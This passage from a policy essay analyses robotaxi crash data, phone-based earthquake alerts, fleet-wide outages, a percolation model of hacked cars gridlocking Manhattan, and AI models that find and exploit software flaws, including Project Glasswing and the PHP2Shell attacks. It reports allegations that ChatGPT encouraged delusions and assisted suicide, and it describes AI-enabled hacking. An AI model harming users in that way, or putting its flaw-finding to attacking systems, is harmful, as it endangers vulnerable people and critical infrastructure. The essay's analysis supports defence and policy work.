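The robotaxis might not stay at 0.67 either. Waymo's record comes from surface streets in cities that it has mapped in detail and that get little snow. Copenhagen has colder winters and far more cyclists than Phoenix. Waymo's cars had 86 percent fewer injury crashes with cyclists than the benchmark, but the IIHS team found only three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether the cars did better or worse than people. According to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), Waymo has kept its advantage as it has grown and now has to prove it outside its home market.

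A good average can also hide trouble with unusual situations. In June 2026, Waymo had to recall nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Daniel Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Such trouble could be more frequent in another country, because a road layout that is rare in Arizona may be common in Denmark.

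More importantly, WeRide would supply the Danish fleet, and Waymo's record is not evidence about WeRide. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that even within the United States, the other companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate their crash rates. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, had 41 crashes without a human driver that the IIHS team judged serious enough to report to the police, but nobody can tell whether that number is high without knowing how far its cars drove.

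A host state can fill part of this gap with a pilot. A hundred robotaxis would drive about 5 million miles in a year. If human drivers would have had five injury crashes over that distance and the robotaxis had none, luck would be an unlikely explanation, but it would still be quite plausible if the robotaxis had two. The government would learn almost nothing about serious injuries in one year, so it would have to rely on foreign evidence or wait longer.

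It should also ask passengers how they would otherwise have traveled. The formula assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile someone would have driven. But robotaxis add traffic when they carry passengers who would have taken the metro and when they drive empty between passengers. Teoh and colleagues warn that this extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the population.

### Earthquake warnings from millions of phones

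Google's Android Earthquake Alerts come closer than any robotaxi fleet to being one system for the whole world. An earthquake sends out a fast, weak wave followed by a slower, more destructive one. If many phones lying still in one area detect shaking at once, Google's servers estimate the earthquake's position and strength and warn people farther away. The warning travels faster than the destructive wave, so some people get several seconds, or occasionally much longer, to move away from windows or take cover under a table.

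*Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Allen et al., 2025, *Science*) describes three years of operating a phone-based earthquake warning system. The system detected an average of 312 earthquakes a month and sent about 18 million alerts a month across 98 countries. Among people who gave feedback on an alert, 85 percent had felt shaking. The alert arrived before the shaking for 36 percent, during it for 28 percent and after it for 23 percent.

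These figures measure whether the warnings were timely and correct, not how many injuries they prevented. Measuring that would require comparing people who received warnings with similar people who didn't. The sample of people who answer a survey on their phones is also unrepresentative, because it leaves out anyone who got no alert and anyone the earthquake killed.

The system performed worst when people most needed it, in the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck southern Turkey before dawn on February 6, 2023. That earthquake and a second large one the same day killed more than 55,000 people in Turkey and Syria. The BBC reported in July 2025 that Google's software had estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. As a result, only 469 phones received the strongest warning, which sounds a loud alarm even on a silenced phone. About half a million received a weaker notice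 meant for light shaking, which a sleeping person could easily miss. Around 10 million people were close enough to have received the strongest warning, some up to 35 seconds in advance.

Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had performed well. Its researchers later changed the software and reran it on data from the first earthquake. The revised version would have sent the strongest warning to 10 million phones. This is a real improvement, but the test was weak because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong.

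Worldwide data give a warning system more chances to learn from its mistakes than national data can, because one country may wait decades for a great earthquake. A correction that Google makes after an earthquake in Turkey can protect people in Nepal or Peru, including those in places that have no warning network of their own. But the instruments in national networks measure the ground more precisely than phones do, and they can cover remote areas and the seabed, where there are few phones. A country can combine the two, as on the American west coast, where Android phones pass on warnings from the public ShakeAlert network.

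### Privacy and dependence

A robotaxi's journey records and camera footage can also harm or help the passengers and passers-by who appear in them. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that American police had obtained warrants for Waymo's video, which may help them solve a hit-and-run but could also help them identify people at a protest. To measure the loss of privacy, a government could require operators to publish every data breach, every official request for recordings and every case in which staff looked up a passenger without good reason. It should compare the results with those for ordinary taxis booked through an app, since these already keep a record of each trip.

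Dependence on a service can turn a gain into a loss even without a crash or leak. After the BBC's report on Turkey, the seismologist Harold Tobin worried that some countries might decide not to build an earthquake warning system because Google already provides one. Their people would then have less protection than before if the service failed or Google ended it. A city can come to depend on robotaxis in the same way, so a fair measurement would also compare people who lose the service after ten years with people who never had it. The most severe case would be the whole fleet stopping suddenly.

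### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The harms are harder to establish when a system mostly talks to people in private. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, as Florida had done in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

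These are allegations, and the evidence for them is of a different kind from Waymo's crash counts. A court can decide whether ChatGPT contributed to one person's death, but its verdict will not show how often such deaths happen. A low overall rate also does not excuse a company in a particular case.

Figures about users in distress can't show how ChatGPT affects them either. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people. Many of them would have been in danger without ChatGPT, and it may have persuaded some to seek help. To measure its effect, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without the chatbot, or see what happened when OpenAI introduced a safeguard in one country before another.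 Either study would probably need OpenAI's cooperation, because it holds the records.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

Sometimes the people who benefit most from a safer system are not its customers. By Waymo's figures, its cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with the 93 expected from the benchmark, and most pedestrians pay Waymo nothing. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. In the smaller IIHS sample, the Waymo was usually the car in front, so some of the remaining risk falls on people in the car behind.

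Earthquake alerts help people with an Android phone and a working connection, and probably do the most good where the state has built no warning network. Most ChatGPT users may get useful advice while a much smaller number, some of them children or people in crisis, suffer serious harm. Adding up results across the whole population would make that look like a clear gain, so a government should also report results for the groups most at risk.

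Robotaxis will probably come first to large cities, where there are enough passengers to pay for them. People there would get most of the protection, while taxi drivers would lose work. A villager who never rides in a robotaxi would gain little from a fleet in Copenhagen, but would share the consequences if a foreign government used the fleet to put pressure on Denmark.

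## Estimating the damage when every copy fails at once

A bad update, a lost connection or a power cut can stop a robotaxi fleet, just as an order from a foreign government can. To compare such stoppages with the injuries the fleet prevents, a host state has to estimate how often they would happen and how much harm they would do.

### Why the average number of failures misleads

In the earlier example of a fleet of 10,000 cars, either about ten cars stop each day independently, or a shared fault stops all of them about once in 1,000 days. Both cases average about ten stopped cars a day, but the damage differs. With independent failures, a day with 30 or more stopped cars would come only about once in 11,000 years.

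If the operator has ten tow trucks and each needs 20 minutes per car, the ten cars that fail independently on an ordinary day each block the road for 20 minutes, for a total of a little over three car-hours. After a mass stop, the same trucks would need two weeks to remove 10,000 cars if nobody could restart them, and the average car would block the road for a week. Spread over 1,000 days, that is almost 1,700 car-hours a day, about 500 times as much. A real city would borrow more trucks and push cars aside, which would lower the ratio, but help would still be scarce with thousands of cars stopped at once.

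Real fleets fall between these extremes. Karl Fleming, an engineer at the American nuclear company General Atomic, introduced a simple way to describe them in the 1970s while studying backup systems in power plants. In his beta-factor model, beta (β) is the share of a component's failures that come from causes that disable every copy at once. If each copy fails with probability *q*, shared causes contribute β*q* and the copy's own faults contribute (1 − β)*q*.

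Even a small beta greatly raises the chance that a plant will lose both of its backup generators. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing when needed. With a beta of zero, the chance that both fail together is one in a million. With a beta of 0.05, meaning that one failure in twenty is shared, it is (0.95 × 0.001)² + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 51 in a million, which is about 50 times as high. In the fleet of 10,000 cars, the whole fleet would stop about every 55 years with a beta of 0.05, and every five and a half years with a beta of 0.5.

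Engineers usually estimate beta from past failures or by scoring how much the copies have in common. Both methods are hard to apply to a robotaxi fleet because beta depends so much on the type of fault. Mud on a camera stops one car, but if every car needs the same security certificate to contact the servers, they may all stop when it expires. The map of control points is a good place to start looking for shared causes, since anything that every car depends on is a possible one.

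The model also assumes that a shared cause disables every copy, but in practice it may disable only some. Later models let the number of disabled copies vary, and a government would need that flexibility to describe what happened in Wuhan.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis began stopping in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. The police received the first calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

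One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of a ring road when his car stopped. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after the emergency call system responded.

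A traffic police officer said in a video that the failure had affected at least 100 cars, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Other accounts range from "dozens" to "more than 100", and none of the higher figures has a better source than the officer. Caixin puts the Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars, so perhaps a tenth of it stopped. The failure could have stopped a much larger share of the cars carrying passengers that evening, but Apollo Go has not published how many were on the road.

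Police reported no injuries, although Wang mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had rear-ended. CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* repeats a count of at least three accidents linked to the stoppage. The lack of injuries was partly luck, because a car stopped on an elevated road at night endangers everyone behind it.

The police's preliminary explanation was a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the servers was more likely than a failure of the driving software. That would fit the messages passengers heard and the way operators design robotaxis. A car can drive for a while without a connection, but its operator may program it to stop when it can no longer get help. In July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), presented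 a communication breakdown as the established cause but cited no official finding.

Even if Zhu is right, it is still unclear what cut the link. It could have been a crashed server, a bad update, a fault in the phone network or an attack, and each would call for a different remedy. On April 2, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the results of an investigation. Five months later, Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), and no official finding appears to have come out since. People who call the stoppage a cyberattack are therefore guessing. Apollo Go's new terms of use list hacking as a known risk, but also power cuts and network faults.

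Apollo Go had been carrying passengers in Wuhan without a driver since August 2022, about 1,300 days. One mass stoppage in that time makes the invented rate of one in 1,000 days look plausible, but it's also compatible with a true rate of one every eight months or one a century. A government estimating the rate for its own fleet should therefore try a wide range.

### The months after the stoppage

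The service took much longer to recover than the roads did. Apollo Go suspended all rides in Wuhan the next day. It also stopped serving other cities, and by June it had reopened in Shenzhen and Chengdu but not in Nanjing or Hefei, according to the Chinese columnist 王's *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (2026). Users in Wuhan reported completing rides in outlying districts in August. In late November, Apollo Go was testing in one district to prepare for a phased commercial return, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

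Other companies lost time too. In late April, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Companies could no longer add robotaxis, start pilots or enter new cities. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* notes that Reuters could not confirm the report at the time. The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that regulators completed an industry-wide review in late June and that permits gradually resumed in some cities. By October, the carmaker Xpeng had a new license to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

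An estimate that covers only the night of the failure would be much too low. When nobody knows why a hundred cars stopped, a regulator has to assume the same thing could happen wherever the system runs. A host state might have to suspend its own fleet because of a failure in another country, and its passengers would go back to riding with human drivers for months. The damage grows the longer the operator takes to explain the failure.

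### When the emergency itself stops the cars

On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco hit 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Fortune (2025). It knocked out traffic lights and disrupted mobile networks. Many of Waymo's roughly 1,000 robotaxis in the city stopped in the street. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo suspended service that evening.

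Waymo's software treats an intersection with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it's safe to go, and the blackout caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for an answer on streets that were already jammed.

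So the cars' shared weak point was a queue. As a made-up example, 20 workers who each take a minute per request can answer 1,200 requests an hour. At 1,000 requests an hour, few cars wait long. At 1,500, which is 50 percent more, the queue grows by up to 300 an hour, and each waiting car may be blocking an intersection.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that the stopped robotaxis were then blocking one another, so workers might have to free particular cars first. This is hard if the software and the remote staff treat each car as a separate case. Stopping to wait may be the safest choice for a single car but a bad one when a thousand cars do it at once.

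Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It later updated the software to account for regional power failures. The city's emergency managers were still angry in March. Their director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told a hearing that police and other responders were having to move robotaxis themselves and had become "a default roadside assistance" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

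The event that stopped the cars in San Francisco also made the city need its roads more, whereas the Wuhan fleet failed on an ordinary evening. An earthquake could do the same as in San Francisco on a larger scale, by cutting power and phone connections just as ambulances and fire engines set out. Multiplying the average chance of a mass stop by the average chance of a disaster would then badly underestimate how often the two coincide.

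### The CrowdStrike update

The clearest example of a shared fault comes from ordinary software. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On July 19, 2024, it sent a faulty update to customers' Windows machines. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

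Unlike Apollo Go, CrowdStrike published a detailed explanation within three weeks. The update made the program look for a 21st piece of input when there were only 20. The program read memory it shouldn't have, and because it ran deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed. A fault in CrowdStrike's automatic checks let the update through. The company had tested earlier updates of this type, but none had used the 21st input.

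CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't help computers that had already crashed. Many couldn't stay on long enough to receive a correction, so technicians had to delete a file by hand on each one. CrowdStrike needed about ten days to get nearly all of them working again. A robotaxi operator could face the same problem if a bad update disabled the part of the car that receives updates. The time needed to repair the cars in person is therefore an important part of the estimate.

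The 8.5 million computers were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The damage was so large because CrowdStrike's customers included many airlines, banks and hospitals, which buy security software because a breakdown would do serious harm. Market share alone would have made the company look unimportant. Similarly, a government would learn little from the fleet's share of all cars if it carried half of the city's dialysis patients.

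### How many stopped cars it takes to block a city

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) examines what would happen if hackers disabled many cars in Manhattan at once. It uses percolation theory, which describes how scattered obstacles join up into a barrier.

A stopped car on a two-lane road leaves room to pass. Two stopped cars in different lanes block the road if they are close enough together, which in the model means that their centers are less than 14 meters apart. For two cars at random places on a road of length *L*, the chance of this is *a* = (14/*L*) × (2 − 14/*L*), with *L* in meters. On a one-kilometer road, *a* is about 2.8 percent. If each lane has *n* stopped cars, there are *n*² pairs that could block the road, and the chance that at least one does is

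*P* = 1 − (1 − *a*)ᴺ, where *N* = *n*².

Doubling the number of stopped cars quadruples the number of pairs, so the danger rises quickly. Blocking a three-lane road takes a row of three cars. The chance for any one group of three is only *a*², but there are *n*³ groups. The table gives this formula's results for a one-kilometer road.

| Stopped cars in each lane | Chance of blocking two lanes | Chance of blocking three lanes |
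|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 2% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 12 | 98% | 74% |

The formula closely matched the researchers' traffic simulations. It also worked when they took the positions of real cars from American traffic recordings and treated a random selection of them as stopped.

They then applied the formula to a map of Manhattan, blocking each street with the probability it gave for that street's length and number of lanes. While few streets are blocked, drivers can go around them. As more close, the detours close too, until the open streets no longer connect. In the model, the network broke into separate pieces at about 13 stopped cars per kilometer of lane, or one every 77 meters. Below about 10 per kilometer, people could still reach hospitals and fire stations from nearly everywhere. Above 20, almost every street was blocked.

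Stopping 20 percent of all cars at rush hour would freeze Manhattan's traffic, according to Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), the university's summary of the study. Stopping 10 percent would keep emergency vehicles from getting through quickly. The four largest carmakers each had around 10 percent of the cars registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues calculated that disabling one maker's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40 percent chance of breaking up the road network, and disabling two makers' cars would have a more than 95 percent chance.

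These thresholds assume that all the cars stop at the same moment, at random places, and that nobody moves them. Real cars might coast to the curb, police might push some aside, and an ambulance can sometimes use a sidewalk, so the true thresholds could be higher. But the main model ignores the traffic jams that build up behind blocked streets and spread to open ones. *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, a follow-up by Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, found that even a low share of hacked cars causes serious gridlock given enough time. Attackers could also choose bridges and tunnels instead of random places. Manhattan's grid offers many detours, so a city with fewer could be easier to block. The researchers did not estimate how likely such an attack is.

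A first robotaxi fleet would be far below these levels. In the model, more than 95 percent of Manhattan's streets stayed open with fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars. Wuhan had about 100. The scenario fits privately owned connected cars better, since there are many more of them. But blockages can be much worse in some areas than the city average. In one simulation, 2,500 stopped cars blocked over 70 percent of the roads just south of Central Park. Robotaxis tend to gather where passengers are, so a government should calculate the density for the city center, the airport road and the streets around hospitals. A center with 200 kilometers of lanes would reach the critical density with 2,600 stopped cars.

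### One supplier or several

An obvious remedy is to avoid relying on one system. The best-known argument for this is *CyberInsecurity* (2003), a report by the security specialist Dan Geer and six colleagues. Microsoft's Windows then ran on the great majority of personal computers, so one flaw could let an attack spread to nearly all of them. *CyberInsecurity* called this a monoculture, like a region that grows a single crop, and recommended that governments prevent any operating system from running more than half of the computers in a critical industry.

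The fleet provides a simple test of the argument. If two suppliers replace the single one, each running 5,000 cars and having a mass stop once in 1,000 days, the largest stop from one fault is half as big, but there are twice as many stops, so the average number of stopped cars doesn't change. Two suppliers are better only if damage grows faster than the number of stopped cars. The table compares four arrangements and sets the long-run damage from one ordinary supplier at 100.

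| Arrangement | Largest stop from one fault | Time between mass stops | Damage if twice the cars do twice the harm | Damage if twice the cars do four times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary supplier | 10,000 cars | 1,000 days | 100 | 100 |
| Two ordinary suppliers | 5,000 cars | 500 days | 100 | 50 |
| Four ordinary suppliers | 2,500 cars | 250 days | 100 | 25 |
| One supplier that fails a fifth as often | 10,000 cars | 5,000 days | 20 | 20 |

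The tow trucks and the Manhattan model both suggest that damage grows faster than the number of cars, which favors several suppliers. But thresholds can make two suppliers worse than one. If 4,000 stopped cars are enough to block the city, either supplier can block it alone, and the city comes to a standstill twice as often. If the threshold is 6,000, two suppliers help. The country has to know roughly where its threshold is before it decides how many suppliers to have. Vivek and colleagues suggested twenty separate networks for Manhattan, each serving 5 percent of the connected cars. A hacker who broke into one would then have less than a 10 percent chance of breaking up the street network.

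All of this assumes that the suppliers fail independently. Two independent suppliers would both stop on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If a tenth of each supplier's mass stops came from something they share, such as a cloud company or a mapping service, it would happen about once in 27 years. The suppliers' cars also share the roads, so if 5,000 cars from one supplier stopped in a city, they would obstruct the other supplier's cars.

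The last row of the table represents the main reply to Geer and his colleagues. Security is expensive, and much of the cost is the same for a large company as for a small one. A large operator can afford specialists who attack its own systems, long trials of each update and a second data center. If these measures make it fail a fifth as often, it does less damage on average than even four ordinary suppliers. Having several suppliers also gives a thief more places to break into. Someone who wants to follow one politician's journeys needs access only to the least secure company she uses.

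The reply's arithmetic is correct, but a host state would have trouble confirming that a particular operator deserves this confidence. An operator that has gone three years without a mass stop could still average one a year, because about one in twenty operators with that rate would get through three years by luck. Distinguishing a rate of one stop in 1,000 days from one in 5,000 would take decades of records, and the software would have changed many times by then. CrowdStrike was a leading security company with many careful customers, and they could not have predicted the July 2024 outage from its earlier record.

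The two sides are also partly answering different questions, one about average damage and the other about the worst day. The single strong supplier has the lower average damage in the table, but its worst day still involves all 10,000 cars. A large country with many other ways to travel might accept that risk, but a small one whose ambulances all cross the same two bridges might reasonably pay for a second supplier, even if it expected that to cause more stoppages. It could also keep enough human-driven taxis and buses in service, since a faulty robotaxi update can't stop them.

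## Judging a model that can both protect and attack software

CrowdStrike broke its customers' computers by mistake, but an attacker could stop a robotaxi fleet on purpose by exploiting a flaw in the operator's software. AI models have become very good at finding such flaws. The operator could use a model to find and repair a flaw before anyone attacks, but a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could use the same model to find the same flaw and break in. Finding flaws is therefore a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both protection and attack.

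Protecting software and attacking it differ only after a flaw is found. A defender writes a patch, which is a corrected piece of software, and has to get it onto every machine that runs the program. An attacker writes an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the machine's owner never allowed.

Suppose a bank, a hospital and a water plant all use a program that has a flaw, and its maintainers release a patch on day 30. The bank installs it three days later. The hospital needs two months because it has to test the patch with its scanners. The water plant has to wait until day 300, because it can restart its control computers only during yearly maintenance. If attackers have the model from the start, they have an exploit by day 10. If only defenders have it, attackers learn of the flaw from the patch, which shows where the mistake was, and have an exploit by day 40.

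| | Installs the patch | Days exposed if attackers also have the model | Days exposed if only defenders have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Day 33 | 23 | 0 |
| Hospital | Day 90 | 80 | 50 |
| Water plant | Day 300 | 290 | 260 |

The head start protects the bank completely but shortens the water plant's exposure by only about a tenth. The developer can decide who gets the model first, but it can't make the water plant restart its computers sooner. If nobody with early access examines the program, there is no patch, and attackers may find the flaw first once they get a similar model.

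### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and held it back from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to a dozen technology companies and more than 40 other organizations to secure their software, in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic argued that such abilities would soon spread to people who might not use them safely, so defenders needed them first.

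Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* gives results for two partners. Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, found about 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious, with a lower rate of false alarms than human testers. Mozilla patched 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a comparable scan. Firefox normally updates itself, so those repairs protect people in countries that had no part in Glasswing.

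Repairs to open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects by May 22, and the maintainers had patched 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. They had patched 75 of the 530 most serious ones, about 14 percent, according to figures reposted on longform.social. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The slow pace is partly explained by the program being only six weeks old. But a volunteer who can repair five flaws a month gains little from hearing about fifty at once, and an attacker who stole the list could exploit the other forty-five. Anthropic later promised, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, to shift its help gradually from finding flaws to repairing them.

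Bruce Schneier, a security specialist and one of Geer's co-authors on *CyberInsecurity*, objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to check its figures. After five months, VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings and found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates and contained many discrepancies. VulnCheck still considers AI tools extremely useful for finding flaws.

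The total is therefore hard to verify, although outsiders can inspect Mozilla's patches. More importantly, nobody has measured how many attacks the repairs prevented, which would be the equivalent of Waymo's count of avoided injuries. That would require an estimate of how many of these flaws attackers would otherwise have found and used.

### Proofs instead of patches

A patch removes one flaw and leaves any others in place. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, for every input in a stated range. Verification used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

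In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 22, 2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced a much faster way to formally verify software. Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made code that programmers build into other programs. In some cases, it first had to patch bugs that made the property false.

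Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning to rely on its proofs. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker tests every step and rejects an invalid proof, and the model then tries again. Proofs are also harder to misuse than lists of flaws. A failed attempt may point to a bug, but a finished proof that a library has no memory errors gives an attacker nothing to exploit. The software company Galois argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that defenders could eventually stop racing to patch flaws and instead prove that the flaws are absent.

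That is still some way off. One of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip can't crash with a memory error. The proof holds only if the programs do one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size. People also have to choose the right property to prove, because a program that never crashes may still send a password to the wrong person. And the water plant would have to install the verified version, which brings back the wait until day 300.

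### How dangerous Mythos is to a state

In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found "a step up" over earlier models. The model improved most in simulated attacks that require many steps. But Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could seriously harm well-defended systems. A state would most want to know this, because the systems it depends on most should be among the better defended.

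The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. According to a summary of the review on jc-aiwiki, the number of publicly cataloged flaws rose after Glasswing began, but so did spending on looking for them. A hundred extra engineers with an older model might also have produced a rise.

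Other evidence suggests that Mythos was less exceptional. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that outside tests indicated OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits. Early users found that both models still needed skilled people to direct them. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, told Insurance Journal that Mythos was "a real technical advance" but that policymakers were overreacting to it. The need for skilled people is reassuring about amateurs, but less so about foreign intelligence services, which already employ them.

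On June 11, 2026, Mark Warner, vice-chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, said General Joshua Rudd had told him that within hours, Mythos had broken into almost all the classified systems it was tested on, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. Rudd heads the military's Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign communications and protects the government's networks.

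Accounts differ on what the model did. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing*, which relies on the Associated Press, reports that officials corrected the story, saying Mythos had quickly found flaws in the systems during a controlled exercise but had not exploited them. IBTimes UK found no public confirmation from any agency. The officials' milder version is more credible because they were describing the exercise itself, while Warner was passing on a conversation. Even that version is bad news for the NSA, although classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so a foreign attacker would need another way in to use any of these flaws.

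The exercise also gave the NSA a list of flaws to repair. A state without access to Mythos could not have run the exercise, and may have just as many flaws in its systems without knowing where they are.

While the dispute continued, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that "The timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies gave a similar warning in August and named hospitals and water plants among the likely targets. Some of those companies sell security products and so had a commercial reason to sound worried, but the PHP flaws soon gave others reason to worry too.

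### The race to repair PHP

About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024, researchers found several bugs in it that looked worrying, but nobody could exploit them, so they went unfixed. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, reports that a team at the security firm Calif, working with AI, later showed that attackers could use the bugs to take over web servers. The team reported this to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language.

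The foundation released patches on October 21, 2026, but word of the flaws had leaked early. The first attack attempts came on October 17, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026), and mass activity followed soon after the release. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites to gain time.

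Many other organizations had trouble with the first step. People running websites spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to check that it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). A large company has staff for this, but a village clinic may have no technical staff and a website that an acquaintance built years ago.

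The defenders seem to have won narrowly. Five days after the patches, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass break-ins, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Whittaker also judged that the world had largely avoided a wave of hacks. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, says the exploit was ravaging servers, which conflicts with those accounts. But a quiet intruder could have gone unnoticed. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, also describes a further flaw that got no emergency patch.

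In 2024, the PHP maintainers had limited time and reasonably put off fixing a bug that nobody could exploit. Two years later, AI had made the same bug exploitable, so leaving it unfixed was no longer the right decision. Other projects have similar lists of bugs they consider harmless, and some of those lists are public, so an attacker with a good model doesn't always have to find a new bug.

### When the flaw is in the mathematics

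On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Patching a single program can't fix these weaknesses. The companies told the US government before the public announcement. They didn't name the algorithms, and Anthropic (2026) says they are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

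Encryption relies on problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. If one of them turns out to be easier than people thought, every program and device that relies on it has to switch to another method. Some devices can't, because the old method is built into a chip. Switching also doesn't protect old messages, which a spy may have recorded years ago, hoping to read them later. Someone who could forge the robotaxi operator's digital signature could also send new software to every car. The companies haven't said whether the weaknesses affect signatures of this kind.

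They have said that the threat is not immediate and that a replacement exists. The newer American standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries differently, publishing two new attacks in July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was on a proposed signature scheme and the other on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected a system in use, so publication put nobody at risk, and it helped other researchers avoid a bad design. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing was nearly ideal because the world was choosing new algorithms anyway.

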